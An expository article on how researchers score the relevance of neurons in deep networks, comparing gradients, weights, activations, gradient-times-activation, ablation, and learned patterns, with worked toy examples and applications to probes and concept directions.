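# Measuring the relevance of neurons in deep networks: gradients, weights, activations and learned patterns

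## The measures and what each one asks

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Its basic unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the results together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function g:

y = g(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

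The value y is the neuron's activation on that input, and the list of weights is its weight vector, or filter. A common choice for g is the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. In a feed-forward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as inputs. A deep network has several such layers.

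An image classifier has one output neuron for each class, such as "car" or "boat", and the neuron's value is the class score. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores rather than the probabilities, because the probability of "car" can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Below, f is the output under study, usually a class score.

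People rank neurons and inputs to check models and to change them. A classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting an artefact in its data, and Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, want to catch this before anyone relies on such a model in medicine or in a self-driving car. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, scored neurons for their part in refusing harmful requests. They used the scores to choose which neurons to retrain and left the rest unchanged, updating under 0.03% of the model's parameters, so a different score would have changed which neurons they retrained.

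### Inputs to a neuron, neurons to an output

"Relevance" can mean either which inputs matter to a given neuron or how much a given neuron matters to the network's output. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to wheels but its outgoing weights are all zero, the wheel pixels are highly relevant to the neuron even though it has no effect on the output.

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), a software library for explaining networks, has separate names for the two questions. "Neuron attribution" divides a hidden neuron's value among the network's inputs, while "layer attribution" divides the network's output among the neurons of a hidden layer. According to the paper, both are usually slight modifications of the same algorithms, which is probably why researchers switch so easily between the two questions. Most of the formulas below work for either, with h standing for a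 pixel or for a hidden neuron's activation.

### Gradient, weight and activation

The gradient ∂f/∂h is the rate at which f changes when h changes slightly and everything else at its level stays fixed. If the gradient is −4, raising h by 0.01 lowers f by about 0.04. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradients for all inputs and neurons in a single backward pass. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its summed input is positive and sets it to zero if the sum is negative.

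Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of pixels. The size of each weight is how strongly its pixel affects the score, and the weights are the gradient of the score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the coefficients of that function are the gradients at that image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these gradients and described the large ones as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most.

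The gradient measures local sensitivity, which is easily mistaken for an explanation of the score. According to Montavon and colleagues, the gradient can be used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car in the first place. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) includes a picture of a scooter in which the empty street gets large gradients. The street is not evidence of a scooter, but painting motorbike-like shapes onto it would raise the score.

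Raw weight can be computed without any input. The relevance of inputs to a neuron is given by the neuron's own weight vector. The relevance of a neuron to the output is given by the size of its outgoing weights, measured as the sum of their absolute values or as their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). *NEAT* (2025), a method for finding neurons tied to a concept in language models, includes this norm among its baselines. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether large weights identify important neurons by checking how much the neurons with the largest absolute weights overlap with those whose removal reduces accuracy the most. A weight is the same for every input, so it can only measure how strongly the neuron would affect the next layer if it were active.

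A neuron's activation measures how strongly it responds to a given input, but not what the later layers do with that response. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that activation alone also doesn't show the direction of a neuron's effect, since a ReLU's activation is never negative, even when the neuron pushes the output down.

### The products

The weight-activation product, w·h, is the term that one connection adds to the next neuron's sum. Samek and colleagues compare it with sensitivity on a linear classifier, f = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn. Sensitivity analysis scores feature p by |wp| or wp², whatever the data point. The product scores it by wp·xp, so a feature gets a nonzero score only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the input. A hidden neuron has many outgoing connections, so researchers often combine their products into one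 number. *NEAT* lists the absolute activation times the norm of the outgoing weight vector. Shi and colleagues use the same product with the activation averaged over a dataset, and both versions discard the sign.

A neuron's outgoing weight measures its effect only on the next layer. Gradient times activation, h·∂f/∂h, replaces that weight with the gradient, which measures the effect on the output f through all the later layers, to estimate the neuron's contribution to f. When h is a pixel instead of a neuron's activation, the same formula is usually called "gradient times input".

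*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A model predicts capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x2. But if an investor puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 supplies $105,000 of the resulting $115,000 and x2 supplies only $10,000. Ranking by contribution therefore puts x1 first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradients show where to put new money and the contributions show where the total came from.

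Gradient times activation inherits a weakness, since it takes the slope at a single point and treats it as if it held all the way down to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues give two toy cases, both of which need a small repair. In the first, a neuron y = 2x feeds z = min(y, 1), and x = 1. The output has levelled off, so the gradient is zero and y scores zero, although without y the output would be 0 instead of 1. (The paper prints max where only min levels off as described.) In the second, y feeds max(y − 1, 0). At y = 1.01 the output is 0.01, the gradient is 1, and the score is 1.01, about a hundred times the whole output. (The paper places y just below 1, where the gradient is in fact zero.)

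Papers use "saliency" for different quantities, so comparing their results requires checking the formulas rather than relying on the names. Simonyan and colleagues call the absolute gradient a "saliency map". Montavon and colleagues use "saliency" for the input value, which they multiply by the sensitivity to get relevance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which concerns language processing, keeps "sensitivity" for the gradient but uses "saliency" for the product of gradient and input.

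A neuron's pattern is the direction in which its input varies as its output varies, and it identifies the signal in the data that the neuron detects. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) estimates the pattern from the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output.

### Ablation

Ablation is the most direct way to measure what a neuron contributes to the output. It replaces the neuron's activation with zero, a mean or some other value, runs the rest of the network, and measures the change in the output. For one neuron and one input, the score is the output f with the neuron intact minus f with the replacement. When applied to pixels, the procedure is often called occlusion. Ablation needs a separate run of the network for every neuron or pixel, so it is far slower than computing a gradient. But it measures the effect of a real change of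 realistic size, whereas Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that gradients are inherently local.

The value used to replace a neuron's activation matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero in its main experiments but describes this choice as arbitrary, since nothing makes zero a neutral state for the model. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions over a dataset.

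The argument for optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that does the least damage on average, separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the activation told later layers about the input. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or give later layers a combination of activations that didn't occur in training. Only damage from deletion measures importance. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the activation carried about the input, so any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.

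The excess is large in practice. Li and Janson tested whole attention heads and layer blocks of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the right name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zero ablation typically did more damage than mean ablation there, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing a unit at its mean hurt image classifiers more than fixing it at zero. No single replacement value seems to represent a component's absence reliably in every network.

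| Measure | What it gives | Signed? | Depends on the input? | Needs a dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Local sensitivity | Yes, unless squared or made absolute | Yes, except in a linear model | No |
| Raw weight | Potential influence | Each weight is; a summed size is not | No | No |
| Activation | Presence | Never negative after a ReLU | Yes | No |
| Weight-activation product | Contribution to the next neuron's sum | Yes, for each connection | Yes | No |
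| Gradient times activation | Estimated contribution to the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pattern | Where the detected signal lies in the data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ablation | Effect of removal | Yes | Yes | Not with zero; yes with a mean, resampled or optimal value |

An input-dependent score has to be averaged over a dataset before it can describe a neuron in general, and the result depends on whether the signs are dropped first. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, multiplies the size of the activation by the size of the gradient, so a neuron that suppresses an output can score as high as one that promotes it.

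### Three neurons, worked through

A small network makes the disagreements concrete. Three hidden neurons have activations h1 = 4, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. They feed two ReLU neurons, which feed the output:

u1 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2) = ReLU(2) = 2

u2 = ReLU(−h1 + h2 + 5·h3) = ReLU(−3) = 0

f = 2·u1 + 3·u2 = 4

Since u1 is on and u2 is off, small changes in h1, h2 and h3 can affect f only through u1. The gradient is 2 × 1 = 2 for h1 and 2 × (−2) = −4 for h2. It is zero for h3, which doesn't affect u1.

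| Relevance to the output f | h1 | h2 | h3 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute outgoing weights | 2 | 3 | 5 | h3, h2, h1 |
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 0 | h1, h2, h3 |
| Activation times summed outgoing weights | 8 | 3 | 0 | h1, h2, h3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −4 | 0 | h2, h1, h3 |
| Gradient times activation | 8 | −4 | 0 | h1, h2, h3 |
| Fall in f when the neuron is set to zero | 1 | −4 | 0 | h2, h1, h3 |

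Ranking the three neurons by weight gives the reverse of ranking them by activation. Their gradient-times-activation scores sum to 8 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals the output f, as it must in a ReLU network without biases. The scores therefore divide the output among the neurons, but they don't necessarily predict how it would change if a neuron were removed.

h1 scores 8, but removing it lowers f by only 1. The score would match the effect of removal if the slope of 2 held all the way from h1 = 4 down to 0, which would leave f at −4. But f falls at that slope only until h1 reaches 2, where u1 and f are both zero, and it stays at zero until h1 reaches 1. Below 1, h1 is too small to keep the sum inside u2 from turning positive, and f climbs back to 3. Removing h1 therefore takes away the 4 that came through u1 and adds 3 through u2. Ancona and colleagues give the general identity that the effect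 of setting a value to zero equals that value times the average gradient along the way. Here the average is 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting h1 to 2 lowers f by 4, to 0, which is four times the loss from setting h1 to 0, even though the intervention looks milder.

For h2, the product and the ablation both equal −4 because no ReLU switches between h2 = 1 and h2 = 0. The minus sign means that h2 lowers the output, and setting h2 to 0 raises f to 8.

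Although h3 has the largest weight, it contributes nothing on this input because it is inactive. On another input where h3 = 1 and the others stay the same, u2 becomes 2 and f becomes 10. Gradient times activation is then −4, −1 and 15. The weight of 5 correctly indicated that h3 could matter on an input like this second one, but it was no use for explaining the first. The score of h1 changes from 8 to −4, so its average over the two inputs is 2 if the signs are kept and 6 if absolute values are used.

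The same network illustrates the relevance of a neuron's inputs. On the original input, u2 receives weight-activation products of −4 from h1, 1 from h2 and 0 from h3. So h1 is the main reason u2 is off, even though u2 adds nothing to f.

Rescaling a neuron gives another reason not to treat its weights, activation or gradient alone as its importance to the output. Suppose h2 is a ReLU neuron. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function as before. But h2 now has the largest activation of the three (10), the smallest outgoing weights (0.3 in total) and a gradient of only −0.4. Gradient times activation and the effect of setting h2 to zero are both still −4.

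### Why no single test settles it

Nobody knows the true relevance of a neuron in a trained network, so an odd-looking score may reflect a bad measure or a network that behaves oddly. Judging by eye does not help much, because people favour explanations that match their own expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn. Removing inputs or neurons and watching the output is a better test, but removal is itself one of the measures, so it favours measures that resemble it. Dhamdhere and colleagues make this point about gradient times activation. The result also depends on which output is watched. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit of an image classifier barely changes average accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Researchers have therefore used several kinds of test: synthetic data with known answers, deletion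 of inputs, randomised weights, removal of neurons, and interventions in language models.

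## Weights and patterns in a linear neuron

With a single linear neuron and invented data, we know which inputs carry the quantity the neuron has to compute, because we choose them. The neuron has no bias, so its output is w1·x1 + … + wn·xn. The gradient of this output with respect to the inputs is the weight vector, so any problem with interpreting the weights is also a problem with interpreting the gradient.

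The case against interpreting weights came from brain research. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain recordings to tell, for instance, whether a person is imagining moving the left or the right hand. Many assumed that the channels (electrodes, or small volumes in a brain scan) with large weights were the ones involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call this a widespread misconception. In their example, a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue, because a channel can get a large weight without carrying any signal, or a small weight despite carrying a strong one.

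### A neuron that cancels noise

Kindermans and colleagues reduce the problem to two inputs:

x = (1, 0)·y + (1, 1)·e

A linear neuron receives two inputs, x1 = y + e and x2 = e, where y is the value it has to recover and e is noise independent of y. The weights w = (1, −1) recover y exactly, since x1 − x2 = y. The signal is (1, 0)·y and the distractor is (1, 1)·e.

On its own, x2 predicts y no better than chance. Yet it gets a weight as large as x1's, because the neuron needs it to subtract the noise. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. In Haufe and colleagues' version of this example, the noise is a heartbeat that reaches two electrodes, only one of which picks up the brain signal. They point out that the two nonzero weights prove only that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels.

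Weights can also make an informative input look irrelevant. Suppose a second neuron has to recover e instead of y from the same data. The weights (0, 1) do this perfectly, so x1 gets a weight of zero even though it also rises and falls with e. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give two more reasons why weights can mislead. If two inputs are about equally informative, the fitting procedure may pick one and leave out the other. And if the researcher penalises large weights during fitting, the weights depend on the penalty as well as the data.

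For example, the data point with y = 0.5 and e = 2 is x = (2.5, 2), and its output is 0.5. How much of this output we attribute to each input depends on which part of x we treat as the signal. In each row below, the attribution is the signal multiplied entry by entry by the weights. The sum of the squared weights, w′w, is 2 here.

| What we take to be the signal | Signal in this input | Attribution to x1 and x2 | Sum |
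|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input, x | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | 0.5 |
| A vector along the weights, w·y/(w′w) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| A vector along the pattern, (1, 0)·y | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

The first row is the weight-activation product, and most of it comes from the distractor. Only 0.5 of the 2.5 assigned to x1 is signal. The other 2 is distractor, and the −2 assigned to x2 cancels it. If e had been −2 and y the same, the product would have been (−1.5, 2), so both entries would have changed sign while the output stayed at 0.5.

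The weight-direction attribution doesn't depend on e, but it assigns half the credit to x2, which contains no information about y. Only the pattern attribution assigns all the credit to x1. Whether x2 should get zero is debatable, because the neuron would output 2.5 without it, but zero is correct if we want to know where y is in the input.

All three attributions sum to the output y, but this is not evidence that any of them has found the signal. Kindermans and colleagues show that the estimated signal u·y/(w·u) gives attributions that sum to y for any direction u where w·u is not zero.

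### Turning the distractor

Suppose we keep the signal at (1, 0) and change only the direction of the distractor, from (1, 1) to some other vector (p, q). The weights must pass the signal through unchanged, so w·(1, 0) = 1, and cancel the distractor, so w·(p, q) = 0. The only solution is w = (1, −p/q).

| Distractor direction | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
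| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| (5, 1) | (1, −5) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The weight of x2 can take any value, although x2 contains no signal in any row. In the fifth row, someone ranking inputs by weight would call x2 five times as important as x1.

We can also keep the noise at (1, 1) and move the signal. The weights must still cancel the noise, so they are always a multiple of (1, −1). If the signal moves entirely from x1 to x2, the weights change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and ranking the inputs by the size of their weights gives the same result. If the signal is (3, 2)·y, both inputs contain a good deal of it, but the weights are (1, −1), the same as when it was all in x1. We therefore need data as well as the weights to work out where the signal is.

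Noise that is independent in each input, with the same variance throughout, pulls the weights back towards the signal. No choice of weights can cancel this noise, but small weights limit it, and the smallest weight vector that still passes the signal through points along the signal. Real data contain both shared and independent noise. If each input in the original example also has independent noise with the same variance as e, the least-squares weights are proportional to (1, −0.5), halfway between cancelling the distractor and pointing along the signal. How far a neuron's weights are from its signal therefore depends on how much of the noise its inputs share. Kindermans and colleagues argue from experiments on an image classifier that the noise in the inputs to neurons in deep networks is mostly shared.

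### Deriving the pattern

To estimate the pattern, we turn the problem around and predict each input from the neuron's output. Write the input as

x = a·y + d

where y = w·x is the output, a is the pattern we want, and d is whatever is left over. We require d to be uncorrelated with y, since any part of the input that varies with the output belongs to the signal. (Throughout, "varies with" means linear covariation.) Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives

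cov[x, y] = a·var[y] + cov[d, y] = a·var[y]

and therefore

a = cov[x, y] / var[y]

Each entry of a is the slope of an ordinary regression of one input on the output. Because y is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, we can also write the pattern in terms of the weights and Cov(x), the matrix of the inputs' variances and covariances:

a = Cov(x)w / (w′Cov(x)w)

If y and e both have variance 1 in the two-input example, Cov(x) has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the denominator is 1, so we recover the pattern (1, 0) that we put into the data. The formula also ensures that w·a = 1, so the pattern attribution always sums to the output.

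Haufe and colleagues call the neuron a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to what caused them, and x = a·y + d the corresponding forward model. They prove that each linear backward model has exactly one such forward model. Their version handles several outputs at once by replacing the single variance with the covariance matrix of the outputs, which separates the variation that belongs to each output when the outputs are correlated. If there are as many independent outputs as inputs, the patterns are the inverse of the transposed weight matrix. For the two neurons above, with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1), this gives the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the vectors we used to build the data. The second neuron's pattern has a 1 for x1, although its weight on x1 is 0.

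The pattern also has limits, because it describes what the neuron outputs, including any noise the neuron has failed to remove. With the imperfect weights (1, −0.5), the output is y + 0.5e and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4), so the suppressor has a nonzero value again. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues advise checking a classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

A pattern can also pick out inputs that the neuron doesn't use. If we add a third input x3 = y with a weight of zero, its entry in the pattern is 1, the same as x1's, but changing x3 has no effect on the output. The attribution, which multiplies the pattern by the weights, correctly gives x3 zero. So the pattern shows which inputs contain the signal, but we also need the weights to know which of those inputs the neuron uses.

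A result about least squares shows how much the pattern depends on the data. If we fit the weights to a target t by ordinary least squares, they are w = Cov(x)⁻¹cov[x, t]. When we substitute this into the formula for the pattern, the covariance matrix cancels its inverse, leaving cov[x, t] divided by the variance of the output. The pattern of a least-squares classifier is therefore proportional to the covariance of each input with the target, which we can compute one input at a time without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues note that the equality is no longer exact with penalised weights or other loss functions. It also requires a known target, which a hidden neuron in a deep network doesn't have, so we have to compute the neuron's pattern using its own output instead.

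### When weights and pattern agree

If the output varies, the pattern is parallel to the weights exactly when w is an eigenvector of the input covariance, meaning that multiplying w by Cov(x) can change its length but not its direction. To see this, suppose a = k·w for some number k. Then Cov(x)w = k·(w′Cov(x)w)·w, so w is an eigenvector. Conversely, if Cov(x)w = λw, then a = λw / (λw′w) = w/(w′w), which is parallel to w.

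If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cov(x) is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every vector is then an eigenvector, so any neuron's weights can be used in place of its pattern. For any other Cov(x), this fails for some weights.

Haufe and colleagues give uncorrelated inputs as the condition for weights and pattern to agree, which is close but not exact. If uncorrelated inputs have unequal variances, the weights and the pattern can still rank them differently. With weights (2, 1) and variances 1 and 4, the pattern is proportional to (2, 4), which reverses the order. Correlated inputs can also give the same ranking. If two inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, the weights (1, 1) are an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so the pattern is parallel to them. In the rotation table, weights and pattern agree only in the first row, where the distractor is perpendicular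 to the signal.

Rescaling the inputs to variance 1 each fixes the first of these problems but not the second. Decorrelating them as well would make the weights and the pattern agree, but each new input would then be a mixture of the original ones, so ranking the new inputs would not rank the original ones by relevance.

### Two Gaussian features

In the toy example the neuron can cancel the noise completely, which is rarely possible in practice. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a case in which some noise always remains. A class label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is z plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s1, and the second is only Gaussian noise, with standard deviation s2. The two noises have correlation c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

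w1 = α, w2 = −αc·s1/s2

where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²) makes the weight vector have length 1. The suppressor x2 gets a weight of zero only if c = 0. Its weight is larger than that of the informative feature whenever the size of c exceeds s2/s1. Simply measuring x2 in larger units, which makes s2 smaller, is enough to bring this about.

Wilming and colleagues compute the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the noise alone, which gives αs1²(1 − c²) for the first feature and zero for the second. With the total covariance, which includes the variance of the label, the first entry becomes α(1 + s1²(1 − c²)) and the second is still zero. The second entry is zero because the best weights remove all the noise in x1 that x2 can predict, so what remains in the output is uncorrelated with x2.

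In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and 0 in the second. The noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, with a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel, which has no class information, gets a positive weight twice as large as the first channel's. In their sample, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the classifier's output. By the Gaussian formulas, including the second channel cuts the error rate from about 7% to about 1%, so its large weight is not an accident of fitting. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

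Haufe and colleagues then scaled the example up to 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a stronger distractor occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, and the experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. For each method, they correlated its map of the grid with the true signal pattern:

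| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, with a penalty that favours zeros | 0.65 |
| Weights, with a penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The weights were consistently large in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal, so a significance test would have supported the false conclusion that there was signal there. Overall, though, the weights varied much more from dataset to dataset than the patterns did, because they depend on the details of the noise. Penalising the weights made the maps tidier and somewhat better, but still well short of the patterns. A sparse weight vector also doesn't mean that the signal is in few channels. The plain covariance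 did as well as the patterns, as the least-squares result predicts. The correlation did worse because it divides by each channel's total variation, which the distractor inflates in the upper-left corner.

The correct pattern isn't known for real recordings, but an estimate can be partly checked against physics. Electrical activity from one spot in the brain spreads smoothly across the scalp, so a map of where a signal appears should look as if it came from a single spot. Haufe and colleagues took five rhythms from a 59-electrode recording of a resting person and fitted a single source to each map. The fits correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the weights at only 0.27 to 0.56.

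### Neurons as the inputs of a probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a photograph of a skin lesion contains a band-aid. It is equivalent to one extra linear neuron whose inputs are the network's neurons, so the distinction between weights and patterns applies to it too. The probe's weights specify how to combine the neurons' activations to detect the concept, and its pattern shows which neurons' activations vary with the concept. Neither measures how the neurons affect the network's output, because the probe is not part of the network.

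For a yes-or-no concept with examples labeled +1 and −1, the pattern is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the label's variance. This equals half the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Strictly, this is the pattern for the label rather than for the probe's output, but the two are parallel for a least-squares probe. Researchers who subtract one group's mean from the other's to get a "difference-of-means direction" are therefore computing a pattern.

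In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, and researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. They used three datasets in which they controlled the concept. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. They could then make pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, to obtain the true direction for each pair.

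At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on all three datasets, the pattern was significantly closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the weights closer, but not as close as the pattern. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues also found that the neurons the pattern ranked highest for the timestamp responded to it, whereas the ranking by weight included neurons that responded to other things. The comparison favours the pattern to some extent, because the true direction is the change in activations when the concept appears, which is exactly what a difference of means estimates. But the result shows that the two rankings differ in real networks, and in the way the linear theory predicts.

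The choice matters when researchers use a concept direction to test a network. TCAV, for example, takes the dot product of the direction and the gradient of a class score to find out whether the concept raises or lowers the score. Suppose a concept moves two neurons along (1, 0), as in the toy example, and the gradient of the score is (1, 2). Adding the concept raises the score by 1. But a test that uses the probe's weights (1, −1) gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the researcher concludes that the concept lowers the score.

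Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found that the two kinds of direction also differ in language models. They took hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next, from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning, and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They used 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, to predict whether the model would then answer correctly. The probes' inputs were the coordinates of the hidden states rather than single neurons, but the algebra is the same.

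The probes' weights did not generally point along the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas give the same reason as Haufe and colleagues, which is that the weights also cancel noise.

They therefore steered the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with directions built from group means rather than from probe weights. For each question, they averaged the states that had led to a correct answer, subtracted half the average of the other states, and turned the hidden state of the direct-answer run to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. This is weak evidence for difference-of-means directions in particular, since the average of the correct-answer states alone already gave 80% and 82%.

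### Choosing a direction to remove

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, wanted to stop networks from relying on a particular concept, and had to decide which direction to penalise. The two-input example shows why the probe's weights are a poor choice. Suppose x1 and x2 are activations, y is the unwanted concept, and a later neuron applies weights r = (r1, r2) to them. When y rises by 1, that neuron's output changes by r·(1, 0) = r1. Forcing r to be perpendicular to the pattern (1, 0) makes r1 zero, so the output no longer changes with the concept. Forcing r to be perpendicular to the probe's weights (1, −1) only makes r1 equal to r2. This allows r = (1, 1), and the output still changes with the concept.

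Deleting a direction from the activations works the same way. If we remove the component along (1, −1), both activations become e + y/2, so a new probe can still partly recover the concept from either one. If we remove the component along (1, 0), the activations become 0 and e, which contain no information about y.

Fel and colleagues also show how the two directions are related. For a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between the concept and the activations projected onto v, and let V be the variance of that projection. A least-squares probe maximises R² alone, whereas the difference of means maximises R²·V. This is because, for a balanced concept, R²·V equals (v·Δ)²/4, where Δ is the difference between the group means, and this is largest when v points along Δ. In the example with weights (1, 2), the probe's direction has an R² of 0.84 and a variance of 0.53, whereas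 the first channel has an R² of 0.69 and a variance of 3.27. The probe's direction has the higher R² because there is so little noise along it, even though the data vary little in that direction.

Maximising R²·V^γ gives a family of directions, where γ sets how heavily the variance V is weighted. Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe, and γ = 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows further, the direction approaches that of greatest overall variance, regardless of the concept.

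Fel and colleagues tested this family on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the type of bird. They trained classifiers on a network's activations, penalising gradient times activation along each direction in turn to stop the classifiers from using the background. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. With the least-squares probe's direction, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, lower than with the weights of an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, stayed level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. The nonlinear classifier was about 1.5 points more accurate near γ = 1.5 than with the difference of means, but the linear one did not improve.

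The plateau suggests that the exact difference of means is not essential, but Fel and colleagues prefer it because a simple formula gives it directly. They attribute the poor result at γ = 0 to the penalty falling on directions in which the activations hardly vary, so the classifier can still use the background through directions in which they vary a lot.

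## When gradients, weights and products agree in deep networks

For a single linear neuron, the gradient with respect to an input is that input's weight. Gradient times input is therefore the weight-activation product, which is also how much the output falls when we set the input to zero. So these measures give only two rankings of the inputs, one by weight and one by product.

Some of this agreement holds in deep networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling units, which output the largest of a group of values. In these networks, gradient times input equals the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If there are no biases, it also equals integrated gradients, and its values add up to the output. But gradient times input may not match the effect of removing an input or a neuron.

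### One linear function for each input

For a given input, every ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and every max-pooling unit copies one of its inputs. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which inputs the pooling units copy, only linear layers remain. Without biases, these layers together multiply the input by a single vector v, so f(x) = v1·x1 + … + vn·xn. A small enough change to the input doesn't switch any ReLU or pooling unit, so v is also the gradient. (The exceptions are inputs where a ReLU's sum is exactly zero or two values in a pool tie.) Therefore

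f(x) = x1·∂f/∂x1 + … + xn·∂f/∂xn

This is why the scores of 8, −4 and 0 in the three-neuron network from the first section add up to its output of 4.

The same holds for the neurons of any hidden layer, as long as no connection bypasses the layer and the layers above it have no biases. Biases below the layer don't matter, because they change the activations but not how f depends on those activations.

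*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses a more general property. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its input by any positive α multiplies its output by α^k. Differentiating f(αx) = α^k·f(x) with respect to α and setting α = 1 shows that the gradient-times-input values add up to k·f(x). Bias-free networks with ReLUs or leaky ReLUs have degree 1, even if they also have average pooling or skip connections.

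### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value, f, and then works backwards one layer at a time. Under its basic rule, the z-rule, each neuron j divides its relevance Rj among its inputs in proportion to the terms that make up its sum:

Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj)·Rj, where zj = Σi ai·wij + bj

Here ai is the activation of input i and wij is its weight on neuron j. The bias bj absorbs its share of the relevance. A max-pooling unit passes all its relevance to the input it copied.

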